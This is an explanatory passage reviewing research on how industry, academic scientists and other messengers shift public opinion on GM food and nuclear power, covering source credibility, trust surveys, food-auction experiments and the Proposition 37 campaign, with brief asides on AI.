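# Which messengers shift public opinion about technological risk

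## What a messenger is, and how persuasion is measured

A messenger, or source, is the person or body that an audience believes a message comes from. Psychologists have studied messengers since the 1940s, because most people have to rely on someone else's account of whether a reactor is safe or a new crop harmless. Four kinds of messenger recur in public arguments about risky technologies: companies that make or sell the technology, academic scientists who speak for themselves, activists who switched sides, and bodies such as national academies of science that speak for a scientific consensus. All four kinds now speak about artificial intelligence, but the longest record of polls and experiments on which of them changes minds comes from two older disputes, over genetically modified food and nuclear power.

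Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops or other organisms whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for instance to make a plant resist insects. It reached the shops in the 1990s. Opponents feared cancer, allergic reactions and damage to the environment, according to *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture* (2026). Biotechnology companies, many governments and most of the scientists who assessed the evidence reassured the public, while environmental organisations such as Greenpeace warned of the risks. According to *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum, Wagner and colleagues, 2004), many observers thought people opposed GM food because they had misjudged the risks, and recommended giving them accurate information from trusted sources. The British public was more unsure than hostile. In *GM Food*, a survey of 1,363 people by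 the polling company MORI for the University of East Anglia in summer 2003, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. About 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, and only 19% felt confident that the government regulated it adequately. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*, which draws on the same survey, treats the dispute as part of a wider shift from deferring to official judgements towards being sceptical of them.

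The dispute over nuclear power is older than the one over GM food and involves similar groups. People feared an accident that would spread radiation over towns and farmland, and waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Electricity companies, reactor manufacturers, government energy agencies and many nuclear engineers reassured the public, while environmental groups, people living near proposed sites and a minority of scientists warned of the dangers. Unlike GM food, nuclear power had real disasters, most notably Chernobyl in 1986, so the public had events to react to as well as what these groups said. People were also more worried about nuclear power. In MORI's 2003 survey, 45% of Britons were very concerned about radioactive waste, compared with 24% for GM food.

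### Source credibility

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a messenger knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). A messenger can have one without the other. An engineer who works for a power company knows more about its reactor than almost anyone, yet listeners may suspect that she would keep quiet about a fault. They may trust a neighbour to be open with them even though he knows nothing about reactors. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, divide trustworthiness into care for the public's safety and openness about what one knows. In their review of the research, scientists and doctors do fairly well on all counts, while politicians and industry do worst on care and honesty. Because the audience makes these judgements, the same physicist may be credible to one audience but not to another.

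*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) set the pattern for later work. The two Yale psychologists gave students in a history course a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions of the day, including whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Students read identical articles attributed to different sources. The submarine article was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory and whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1% rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what they thought was an unrelated national survey, then immediately after reading and again four weeks later.

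Straight after reading, the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away, was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The gap varied by topic. On the submarine, the net share was 36% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one. On the future of cinemas, the distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The source's name affected whether students accepted an article's conclusion, but not how well they learned its facts.

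Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the argument but no longer spontaneously connected it with its author, so they had less reason to reject it. Psychologists call this kind of delayed gain the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that reviewers in 1973 found the effect too unreliable to be worth further study. The paper's own meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, found that distrusted sources did gain over time when the arguments and the doubts about the source both had a strong effect at first. The gain was larger when people learned who was speaking only after they had taken in the message, as in Hovland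 and Weiss's experiment, where the names were printed at the end of each article.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on this one experiment. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions, and students in a lecture room are a captive audience. Hovland and Weiss also didn't give anyone the articles without a named source, so the gap could mean that Oppenheimer's name helped or that *Pravda*'s hurt. They favoured the second explanation and called for a neutral baseline to settle the question.

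### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about who persuades the public are based on trust ratings, survey experiments or opinion trends, and writers can easily cite one as if it were another.

A trust rating is the share of poll respondents who say they trust a messenger. MORI, for example, asked Britons how far they would trust various organisations and people "to tell the truth about genetically modified food", on a scale from "trust a lot" to "distrust a lot". Such questions are cheap, can cover a whole population, and produce fairly stable rankings. In Eiser and White's postal surveys on mobile phones and on the redevelopment of former industrial land, scientists and doctors ranked near the top and business and national government lower down, as others had found for food and bathing water. These ratings indicate whom people might listen to, but the respondents have heard no message, so the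 poll cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different messages, or the same message from different messengers, and compare their answers. Because chance alone decides who reads what, they can attribute differences between the groups to the message or the messenger. These experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect, but their setting is artificial. Respondents read a text they might never have opened at home, see no opposing reply, and usually report their views minutes later. Effects measured that soon may not last. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of credible sources was much larger on the first day than it was later.

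Opinion trends come from polls that repeat a question over months or years. They measure change in the public itself, under the combined influence of advertising, news and argument, but cannot show what caused it. British opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% in late summer, and that summer the country held *GM Nation?*, a government-sponsored public debate. The polls cannot show that the debate caused the fall, because many other things happened in the same half-year and MORI asked the question in a different questionnaire the last time. Support for GM food also did not rise over those months; people moved into the "neither" and "don't know" columns instead. Comparisons with MORI's 1996 poll are even less reliable, since it used different wording and telephone interviews.

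Of the three measures, people most often read too much into trust ratings. High trust in a messenger doesn't necessarily mean she will change minds, but campaigners who see that, for example, 80% of the public trusts doctors conclude that doctors should deliver the message. People may trust a messenger because she already agrees with them, in which case she has few of them left to persuade. They may also have answered a different question from the one asked. In Eiser and White's mobile phone survey, respondents expressed high trust in friends and family as a source on the risks, yet reported knowing more about those risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that the respondents were saying whether they trust their friends in general.

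### Does trust shape attitudes, or follow them?

A deeper problem with trust ratings is the direction of cause. People who trust a technology's regulators tend to accept the technology, but this doesn't show that trust produces acceptance. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) compared two explanations, using three sets of data on the British public's views of GM food. In the "causal chain" account, people who trust the regulators judge the risks to be lower and the benefits higher, and so accept GM food. In the "associationist" account, people start with a general liking or dislike of GM food, and their answers about risk, benefit and trust all express it. If the associationist account is right, that general feeling should explain much of the correlation between their answers.

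The data favoured the second account. Affect, a simple good or bad feeling about something, explained much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance had in common. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was "an expression or indicator" of how acceptable people found GM food, rather than what determined it. On this view, someone who finds GM food repellent comes to distrust a regulator that approves it. Improving the regulator's reputation would then do little to make the food more acceptable, and the remedy of accurate information from trusted sources would wrongly assume that trust leads to acceptance.

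An experiment on the same question had a similar result. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) tested whether trust mediates the effect of information on attitudes among 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The information did not change attitudes, so there was no effect to mediate.

Other researchers read the connection in the opposite direction, with trust shaping attitudes. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* (2025) cites a survey of 8,821 people in which trust in scientists and watchdogs strongly predicted attitudes to GM plants, and concludes that building such trust should be a priority. But "predicted" here means only that the two were correlated, which both accounts expect. Mallinson (2018), in *Why Rational Argument Fails*, found that trust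 in institutions was associated with acceptance of GM food but had only a minor influence on it. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the field and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people concerned, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause. The same limit applies to Poortinga and Pidgeon's data, which can fit one account better than the other without ruling either out.

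Trust is partly a by-product of attitudes, but it also responds to conduct. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which Paul Slovic and colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some favourable (such as good records of fuel shipments) and some unfavourable (such as poor records). The unfavourable statements lowered trust in the managers more than the favourable ones raised it. Slovic's team measured only trust in the managers, so the results don't show whether anyone's opinion of nuclear power changed.

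### How to read an effect size

Experimenters seldom report persuasion in percentages. They use a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g* (the two differ by a small correction for sample size):

*d* = (average answer in one group − average answer in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. Dividing an effect by it makes a result from a five-point scale comparable with one from a hundred-point scale. As a rough guide, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is very small and one of 0.5 is moderate.

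*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, reports that telling people that scientists agree had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on belief in the facts and 0.55 on belief that scientists agree. These effects can be converted into shares of people if we assume that belief in a statement, such as that GM food is safe to eat, follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve across the public, and that everyone above a fixed cut-off counts as a believer. If 40% believe the statement at the start, the cut-off is 0.25 standard deviations above the average. An effect of 0.12 raises the average to within 0.13 of the cut-off, which increases the share of believers to about 45%. For a belief that also starts at 40%, an effect of 0.55 increases the share to about 62%.

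The same two effects produce smaller increases when only 10% of people hold the belief at first, because fewer people are near the cut-off. The share rises to about 12% with the first effect and 23% with the second.

The same conversion helps interpret the best summary of how much a source's credibility affects persuasion. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 datasets covering 4,502 people. Experimenters had attributed a message to a credible or a non-credible source and measured attitudes at least twice. The percentages in the table assume that 40% of people would accept the claim from the non-credible source.

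| Audience | Effect at once | Share who accept it from the credible source | Effect about two weeks later | Share who accept it then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.35 | 54% | 0.21 | 48% |
| No existing attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 69% | 0.35 | 54% |
| Existing attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 49% | 0.16 | 46% |

On average, the advantage of a credible source shrinks over two weeks but does not disappear, although at Yale it had disappeared after four weeks. The advantage is largest, and shrinks fastest, among people who know little about the subject and have no opinion yet. It is much smaller from the start among people who know the subject well and have already formed an opinion.

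All these figures compare a credible speaker with one the audience doubts. A company can use them to decide whether to make its case itself or leave it to a university professor, but not to judge whether speaking in its own name would be better than saying nothing.

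## Industry: how audiences discount a speaker with something to gain

The company that makes a product has usually tested it more than anyone else, so its scientists ought to be good people to ask whether it is safe. But the company is also an interested party, meaning it gains if the audience believes its message. Listeners who know this are less persuaded by its spokespeople than they would be by someone with nothing to gain who said the same thing.

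### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

The social psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed an explanation for the discount in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). They suggested that people use what they know about a speaker and her situation to predict what she will say. Listeners expect a pesticide company's chemist to say that its pesticide is safe, so they can explain her statement by her job without supposing that it is true.

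Listeners may doubt the chemist for either of two reasons. If they suspect knowledge bias, they think she is sincere but has a skewed picture of the facts, perhaps because she has spent her career among people who believe in the product and has mostly read the company's own studies. If they suspect reporting bias, they think she knows the truth but won't tell it, perhaps because she would lose her job.

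In one experiment, students read a speech by a mayoral candidate who took the environmental side in a dispute over a company that was polluting a river. Some students were told that the candidate had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience; others were told that the background or audience was pro-environment. The speech changed students' opinions more when they had expected the candidate to side with business. Students also thought him less sincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear.

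Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the discount should be. In its odds form:

odds that the product is safe after the message = odds before × (chance of hearing the message if the product is safe ÷ chance of hearing it if the product is unsafe)

Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a product is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. An independent assessor calls products safe 90% of the time when they are safe and 20% of the time when they are not. Her "safe" verdict multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.20), to 18 to 1, and raises the listener's confidence to about 95%. A company calls its products safe 99% of the time when they are safe and 90% of the time when they are not. Its "safe" verdict multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the listener ends up about 81% sure. He can discount the company's statement without thinking it is a lie, because the company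 would probably have said the same about an unsafe product.

Either bias could produce the company's 90%. If its tests miss half of all real faults and its managers keep quiet about 80% of the faults they find, an unsafe product is called safe in 50% of cases through knowledge bias and in another 40% through reporting bias. If the managers became perfectly honest, the listener's confidence after hearing "safe" would rise to about 89%, still short of the assessor's 95% because the tests would still miss half the faults. Perfect tests with equally secretive managers would raise it only to 83%. With these numbers, honesty would help the company more than better tests, though it would need both to match the assessor.

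The result is very different when the company says that its own product is unsafe. It says this about 1% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so the statement divides the odds that the product is safe by ten and cuts the listener's confidence in its safety from 80% to about 29%. The same warning from the assessor would cut it to 33%. A company's admission is a costly signal, a statement that people believe because making it harms the speaker. AI executives who warn about their own product might gain credibility this way, if listeners think that the warning really harms them.

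This account covers only bare verdicts, such as "our product is safe", and not arguments from an interested party that the audience can check for itself. It applies equally to opponents. If a campaign group condemns every new product, safe or not, its warnings should count for as little as the company's reassurances.

### Where the public ranks industry

Americans do rank industry low as a source on GM food. Lang and Hallman (2005), in *Who Does the Public Trust?*, asked people how far they trusted various organisations on the subject and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together items whose ratings rise and fall together. Three groups emerged:

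| Group | Who is in it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Scientists, universities, medical professionals | Highest |
| Watchdogs | Consumer organisations, environmental organisations, the media | Moderate |
| Merchants | Industry, grocers and grocery stores, farmers | Lowest |

Respondents grouped farmers, whom one might expect people to like, with the biotechnology industry. The members of this group, the merchants, all sell food, which fits the idea that the public reacts to an interest in the outcome. The federal government was closest to the evaluators but did not fit well in any group. Lang and Hallman saw an obstacle for GM food, since the public did not trust the organisations with the most resources and responsibility for making it safe. Lang's later mail survey, reported in *Elements of public trust in the American food system* (2013), found that trust in different kinds of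 organisation depended on different things, so a reform that reassures people about a regulator may do little to reassure them about a seed company.

An open-ended question produced a similar ranking. Huffman, Rousu and colleagues (2002), in *Who Do Consumers Trust for Information*, asked 318 adults in the American Midwest whom they would trust most for verifiable information about GM food. About 30% named universities, scientists or independent groups, and 20% named the government. Fewer than 6% named private industry, and fewer than 6% named environmental or consumer groups. Many answers were unusable or too rare to classify. Better-educated people were more likely to choose an independent source over industry or government. The respondents had just taken part in an experiment in which some of them read a statement from an independent group, which may have prompted that answer.

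### The food auctions of 2001

In that experiment, economists from two universities and the US Department of Agriculture measured how the messages affected people's willingness to buy GM food. The Economic Research Service's *Consumers React to Biotech Food Information* gives the fullest results, for 172 of the participants. The researchers recruited them by dialling random telephone numbers in Des Moines, Iowa, and St Paul, Minnesota, and paid each of them $40. They invited people to a session on how households choose food and other products, without mentioning genetic modification, so that strong feelings about it would not affect who came.

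*The Value of Verifiable Information in a Controversial Market* (Rousu, Huffman and colleagues, 2002) describes an auction in which participants, in 12 groups of 13 to 16, bid for a bottle of vegetable oil, a bag of tortilla chips and a bag of potatoes. They bid twice on each food, once with a plain label and once with a label stating that it was made using genetic modification. Everyone wrote down a secret bid, and the organisers ranked the bids and drew a number at random. If they drew five, the four highest bidders each bought the food at the price the fifth-highest had offered. Because winners pay someone else's bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the food is worth to them. In an opinion poll, people can claim to be relaxed about GM food without spending any money.

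Before bidding, participants read one or more of three single-page statements, each with its source at the top. In one, a group of biotechnology companies, including Monsanto and Syngenta, called genetic modification potentially the greatest discovery in the history of agriculture, described a rice that could prevent blindness, and pointed out that no illness from GM food had been documented. In another, Greenpeace warned of unknown and possibly catastrophic effects, and recalled that European governments had wrongly reassured people about mad-cow disease. Scientists, professionals, religious leaders and academics with no financial stake approved the third, stating that no approved GM food posed any known unique risk to health, but that the effects on the environment were largely unknown.

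The researchers randomly assigned each of six combinations of these pages to two groups. The table shows how much more or less people bid for the GM version than for the plain one, as a percentage of the average plain bid. It leaves out people who bid nothing for either version.

| Pages read | Oil | Tortilla chips | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | +1% | −4% | +3% |
| Greenpeace | −35% | −35% | −38% |
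| Industry and Greenpeace | −24% | −16% | −29% |
| Industry and independent | −2% | −7% | −1% |
| Greenpeace and independent | −17% | −19% | −22% |
| All three | −11% | 0% | −2% |

People who read only the industry's page bid about as much for GM food as for ordinary food. The companies may have persuaded them, or these readers may never have minded GM food much. Every group read something, so the auctions can't show how people would have bid without any information.

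Greenpeace's page had a large effect, and the industry's page offset part of it. The Economic Research Service concluded that independent information did more than the companies' information to moderate the reaction to Greenpeace. The figures only partly support this. Among people who read Greenpeace's page, the discount on GM versions of the three foods averaged 36% with no other page, 23% with the industry's page and 19% with the independent one. In cents, however, the discount was smaller with the industry's page (13 to 22 cents) than with the independent page (25 to 27 cents). The groups that read the independent page bid more for all the food, so their larger discount in cents was a smaller percentage. Each average comes from about 25 people, too few to rank the two pages.

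The independent page made a clearer difference when people had already read both sides, reducing the discount from between 16% and 29% to between 0% and 11%. This situation is the most like a real public dispute, in which people have heard from both companies and campaigners and want someone to settle the matter. The independent page was also the last one everybody read, which may have given it some extra weight.

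The Economic Research Service also concluded that consumers react to the source of information as well as to its content. The auctions could not separate the two effects, because each source had written or approved its own text, whereas Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. The independent page might have reassured people because of who approved it, or because it conceded some points to each side. Finding out would have required an auction that presented the industry's page under a university's name.

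The Bayesian account does not easily explain Greenpeace's success. The group's opposition to GM food was as predictable as Monsanto's support, and hardly anyone in the wider sample named environmental groups as their most trusted source. One explanation is that people think campaigners have less to gain than companies do, as Lang and Hallman's ranking suggests. Another is that alarming messages carry more weight whoever sends them. Rousu and colleagues cite a survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi (1997), in which people who received conflicting assessments of an environmental risk gave more weight to the higher one, whether the lower one came from industry or government. If that is typical, part of industry's difficulty is that its message is reassuring, and a more trusted speaker would face that part of the difficulty too when giving the same message.

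The auctions also have practical limitations. Huffman, Shogren and colleagues (2003), in *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Genetically Modified Food Labels*, report that only about 19% of the people they contacted came to a session, and warn against generalising beyond the Midwest. Participants bid within minutes of reading, so the auctions did not measure how long the effects last.

### Monsanto's advertising in Europe

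In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seed, ran a newspaper campaign in Britain under its own name. It had become the main target of European protests. It spent about £1 million on the British campaign and also advertised in France. It presented GM crops as a way to grow more food with fewer chemicals, but it also told readers how to contact critics such as Greenpeace and encouraged them to hear every opinion.

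Meanwhile, Monsanto was paying Stanley Greenberg, formerly President Clinton's pollster, to track public opinion. That autumn Greenpeace obtained one of his memos and released it to the press. In it, Greenberg reported an "ongoing collapse of public support" for biotechnology and GM food in Britain. He wrote that his team had repeatedly thought opinion had reached its lowest point and had been wrong each time.

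The memo is good evidence that the campaign failed to stop the fall, because Greenberg had no reason to make his client's results look worse than they were. It is much weaker evidence that the advertisements caused the fall, because opinion might have fallen as far, or further, if Monsanto had not run them. The Prince of Wales attacked GM crops in a national newspaper that June, and in August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The British had also recently learned that mad-cow disease could infect people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe.

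A company's reassurance could make people more worried if they think companies advertise a product's safety mainly when something is wrong with it. If they expect such a campaign for 90% of unsafe products and 60% of safe ones, seeing one should reduce their confidence that the product is safe from 80% to about 73%. This couldn't happen in the worked example above, because the company was slightly more likely to call a safe product safe than an unsafe one. Advertising can also worry people by telling them about a dispute they hadn't noticed. Either effect could have occurred in Britain, but nobody ran the comparison that would show it.

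### Does openness help?

Monsanto printed its critics' contact details to look like a company with nothing to hide. Companies can go further by changing how they do research, for instance by publishing a safety study's plan before starting it and releasing the data afterwards. This makes it hard to hide a bad result, which should reduce suspicion of reporting bias.

In June 2016, researchers ran an online experiment with 1,097 Americans. Most participants read a press release announcing a new GM soybean with better nutritional qualities, from either a university's agriculture department or a company called Virens, both invented for the study. The researchers also varied a passage about research practices. In one version, the organisation promised to build strong relationships with its partners and make wise decisions, in words taken from Monsanto's website. In the other, it promised to register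 its studies in advance, make its data public and explain how it analysed them. Another group read a release from Monsanto itself, and a control group read about a baseball research conference.

Participants trusted the university more than the company on every measure. Open practices helped too, but less consistently. They improved ratings of the organisation's credibility, made people less sceptical of its researchers, and moved the researchers up in rankings of knowledge and ethics. They did not significantly change ratings of the researchers' competence or good intentions. The effects were small, and openness did not close the gap between the company and the university. People who already thought GM food risky had less trust in whichever organisation they read about, much as Poortinga and Pidgeon's associationist account would predict.

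The effect may have been weak partly because participants did not realise the practices were unusual. Nearly half thought that scientists usually have to publish their data, and only a fifth knew that they don't, so a company's promise to publish may have given them little reason to trust it. Openness slightly increased trust in the company, but participants who had read about the soybean did not differ significantly from those who had read about baseball in their views on the safety, risks and benefits of GM food.

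### Proposition 37

Industry can win a public vote even when audiences discount what companies say, as it did in California in November 2012. Proposition 37 would have required labels on food made from genetically engineered plants or animals. Its opponents raised almost $45 million and its supporters almost $11 million, according to McFadden and Lusk (2013), *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California’s Proposition 37*. The opponents' money came largely from agriculture and food companies, which included Monsanto, PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Kraft and Kellogg, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically Modified*. Support repeatedly polled at around 70% until less than a month before the election, but then it dropped, and 51.4% voted No.

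The timing suggests that the campaign mattered, but the evidence is still only an opinion trend. Five weeks before the vote, McFadden and Lusk had also run an experiment with 1,003 Californians from an online panel. At the start, 75.4% intended to vote Yes. The researchers showed each person one of the two television advertisements the campaigns had released by then, chosen at random, and asked again how they intended to vote.

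| Advertisement | Intended to vote Yes before | Intended to vote Yes after | Switched from Yes to No | Switched from No to Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 74.5% | 58.8% | 95 of 503 | 16 of 503 |
| Yes campaign | 76.2% | 75.8% | 38 of 500 | 36 of 500 |

A single showing of the No advertisement cut support by 15.7 points, while the Yes advertisement made no difference overall. The gap between the two audiences afterwards was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect on the scale explained in the previous section and a large one for a single television commercial. Viewers answered straight away and saw no reply from the other side, so each viewing probably had a smaller effect on election day, but the No campaign had the money to repeat its message for weeks.

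The two campaigns' messages are as important as their spending. The No advertisement tested in the experiment pointed out inconsistencies in the proposed law, which exempted some foods, including prepared food. Its argument did not rely on viewers believing that GM food was safe, and a voter could accept that the law had odd exemptions without trusting Monsanto. The Yes advertisement focused on the messengers, reminding viewers how big industries such as tobacco had deceived the public and linking this history to Monsanto. Viewers who already distrusted Monsanto had presumably decided to vote Yes, so there were few people left for the reminder to persuade.

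McFadden and Lusk also tested the No campaign's other main argument, cost. Before showing the advertisements, they asked everyone who intended to vote Yes whether they would still do so if the measure raised food costs by a percentage chosen at random between 5% and 25%. The number of Yes voters fell from 756 to 388. Even at the lower end of the range, more than 30% stopped supporting it. This argument came from a survey question rather than a company, and it was more effective than anything else the researchers tried.

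However, respondents had to take the price rise as given, whereas real voters had to decide whose estimate to believe. IVN's *Proposition 37* (2012) reported that the Yes campaign publicised an estimate of an extra $1.37 a year in household food costs, from a law professor who assumed that most producers would simply print the new label. The No campaign warned of $400. A commentary on the defeat, Food Safety News' *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail* (2012), called the $400 figure an exaggerated worst case and the Yes campaign's claim that labelling would cost nothing even less credible. Voters who discounted both campaigns' figures could still conclude that food would become somewhat more expensive.

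### What the money buys

Industry can pay for company spokespeople, for speakers the public trusts more, or for repeating an argument that doesn't depend on trust. The California evidence is strongest for the last approach. The cost question shifted opinion without a campaigner speaking, and the No advertisement did so with a point about how the law was drafted.

Companies also use speakers whom the public is more likely to trust. One No advertisement featured Henry Miller, a physician and former Food and Drug Administration official, and identified him with Stanford University. He was a fellow of the Hoover Institution, which is based at Stanford, and the campaign changed the advertisement after the university objected. In other disputes, industry has paid former activists to speak for it. Such a speaker should be persuasive as long as listeners think she would have said the same thing without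 the money. If they believe the company picked her because of what she would say, her statement becomes as predictable as the company's own.

Nobody in the California experiment saw the same advertisement with different speakers, so it cannot show how much speakers like Miller added. Other experts also argued against the measure. In *California's Proposition 37*, which appeared in a University of California economics publication, Carter, Gruère and colleagues (2012) argued that it would reduce shoppers' choice and give them imprecise information. When academics reach a company's conclusion for their own reasons, the company can quote them without hiring anyone.

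Support for labelling was also shallow before any money was spent. In *Public Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, Hallman, Hebden and colleagues (2003) first asked Americans what extra information they would like on food labels, and fewer than 1% mentioned GM ingredients. When later asked directly whether GM food should carry a label, 94% said yes. People who agree with a proposal they had never thought about are easy to sway when someone mentions a drawback. Huffman and colleagues note an earlier case in Oregon, where about 70% of voters rejected GM labels in November 2002, although most surveys had found the public in favour.

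The side defending the existing rules does not always have the more effective advertisements. In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which set new welfare standards for farm animals. In an experiment with advertisements from that campaign, the ones in favour did more to raise what people would pay for cage-free eggs than the ones against did to lower it.

Lusk points out in *How Votes on GMO Labeling Change Concern for GMOs* that support for mandatory labels fell during the campaigns in several states, and that this need not mean people had come to think GM food safer or more acceptable. A Californian who voted No because of grocery prices could still believe everything Greenpeace had told her about the risks, so the companies defeated the labeling requirement without having to persuade her that their product was safe.

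## Academic scientists speaking as individuals

A university scientist usually has nothing to sell, so listeners have less reason to discount her statements than a manufacturer's. They may accept a conclusion simply because she holds it, or because they can follow her explanation.

### Deference and explanation

A geneticist who tells an audience that she has studied GM crops for thirty years and feeds them to her children is relying on her listeners to defer to her. They learn nothing about the evidence, and the same words from a stranger would carry little weight. If she instead explains that breeders have long used radiation to alter plant DNA at random, and compares that with inserting one known gene, her listeners can judge the comparison. Most scientists combine the two approaches, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one persuaded the audience.

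According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential psychological theory of persuasion, people who lack the time, knowledge or interest to examine an argument rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials. People who have all three examine the argument itself, and the opinions they form that way last longer. This fits Kumkale and colleagues' finding that a credible source's advantage was largest, and faded fastest, among people who knew little.

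Communication researchers use the term "deference to scientific authority" for a lasting tendency to leave questions to scientists, which goes further than believing that scientists are honest. In a survey of 1,500 New York State residents about agricultural biotechnology, Dominique Brossard and Matthew Nisbet found that people who deferred more to scientists were more favourable to the technology. Chaptman (2007), in *Survey examines Americans' trust in science*, reports that many residents relied on deference instead of news coverage or technical knowledge.

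The survey shows who might be ready to follow a scientist, but it didn't test whether they would, because no scientist addressed the respondents. Another factor, such as schooling, could also make people both more deferential to scientists and more comfortable with biotechnology. Still, this result is harder to explain away than the link between accepting GM food and trusting its regulators, because questions about deference concern scientists in general and the answers are less likely to simply reflect a dislike of GM food.

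Howell (2019), in *Science & the Authoritarian*, argues that deference to scientists disables democratic deliberation on controversial science. A listener who defers to a geneticist on whether a new crop is likely to cause allergies may also defer to her on whether a few companies should own most of the seed supply, a question on which she has no special authority.

Explanation has a different weakness, because people can understand the evidence and still draw another conclusion from it. Lab Manager's *GM Foods* describes an Australian study of women's views by Heather Bray and colleagues. Women trained in plant science said that GM food was safe because nobody had found evidence of harm. Women trained in health science were cautious because they saw too little evidence of safety. Both groups argued from evidence, but they disagreed about whether harm or safety has to be proved. A scientist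 who explains only that no study has found harm would satisfy the first group, but the second would still want more trials.

### Trust in scientists, and trust on GM food

In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, but only 35% said they trusted scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about GM food. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, because the first combines the top two answers on its scale and the second counts only the top one. Just 21% chose the top answer, "a great deal", on the general question.

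Pew's questions about other disputed subjects make a fairer comparison, since they used similar wording. About 55% trusted medical scientists a lot on childhood vaccines, and 39% trusted climate scientists a lot on the causes of climate change. Trust in scientists on GM food was therefore well below trust in medical scientists on vaccines, but only slightly below trust in climate scientists. Confidence in scientists generally was again 76% in Pew's autumn 2024 survey, but general confidence is a poor guide to trust in any one dispute, so pollsters would need to ask specifically about AI to learn whether people would believe an AI researcher.

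Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer intention to purchase GM soybean oil in China*, studied how people with different levels of trust in experts responded to them. In 2018 their interviewers approached 880 people at shopping malls and supermarkets in 13 Chinese cities and asked whether they would buy GM soybean oil, before and after showing them a card. Half the respondents read about the benefits of genetic modification, from research institutes, government departments or GM experts. The others read about the risks, either from environmental organisations or from non-specialists and anonymous internet users.

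About 17% became more willing to buy the oil, 15% became less willing, and two-thirds did not change. People who trusted the experts were more likely to become more willing. The experts described only benefits and the other sources only risks, so the study, like the American food auctions, can't separate the speaker's effect from the message's.

### When scientists contradict each other

A listener who defers to scientists doesn't know whom to follow when they disagree. The assessor in the previous section's worked example called safe products safe 90% of the time and unsafe ones safe 20% of the time, and her listener began 80% sure that the product was safe. If two such assessors independently call it safe, his confidence rises to about 99%. If one calls it safe and the other unsafe, it falls to 69%, below where it started. The warning affects his confidence more than the approval does because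 these assessors call only 10% of safe products unsafe, but call 20% of unsafe products safe.

Dean and Shepherd (2007) gave participants pairs of real messages from different sources, which either agreed or conflicted about the risks or benefits of GM food. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, participants came to see less risk only when the sources agreed, but more benefit whether or not they agreed. The credibility of the sources did not explain these changes.

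The difference may arise because people judge risk and benefit separately. Kim and Fang, in *Decisions to choose genetically modified foods*, sort people into four groups by how much risk and benefit they perceive, including a "tradeoff" group. One good account of a crop that needs less spraying may convince people that the benefit exists, even if another expert thinks it is small. To reassure them about safety, scientists have to persuade them that nothing serious will go wrong, and one informed dissenter may be enough to keep them worried. Dean and Shepherd's results fit this explanation but do not test it.

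Their experiment was part of a project, described in the University of Surrey's *Communication partnerships*, on whether Britain's Food Standards Agency should join with other organisations to inform the public about risks. The finding on risk gives an agency that wants to reassure people a reason to choose partners who will agree with it in public, but not a reason to ignore who those partners are. In other studies at the same university, students read about experts who disagreed over GM food, and the experts' influence did vary with their credibility. It also varied with how many took part in the dispute, the role students thought the experts played in society, and the kind of uncertainty involved.

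### What nuclear experts believed and what viewers heard

Hardly anyone hears from a representative sample of scientists. People hear from the ones journalists interview, and if those scientists hold unusual views, even a public that readily defers to scientists will disagree with most experts.

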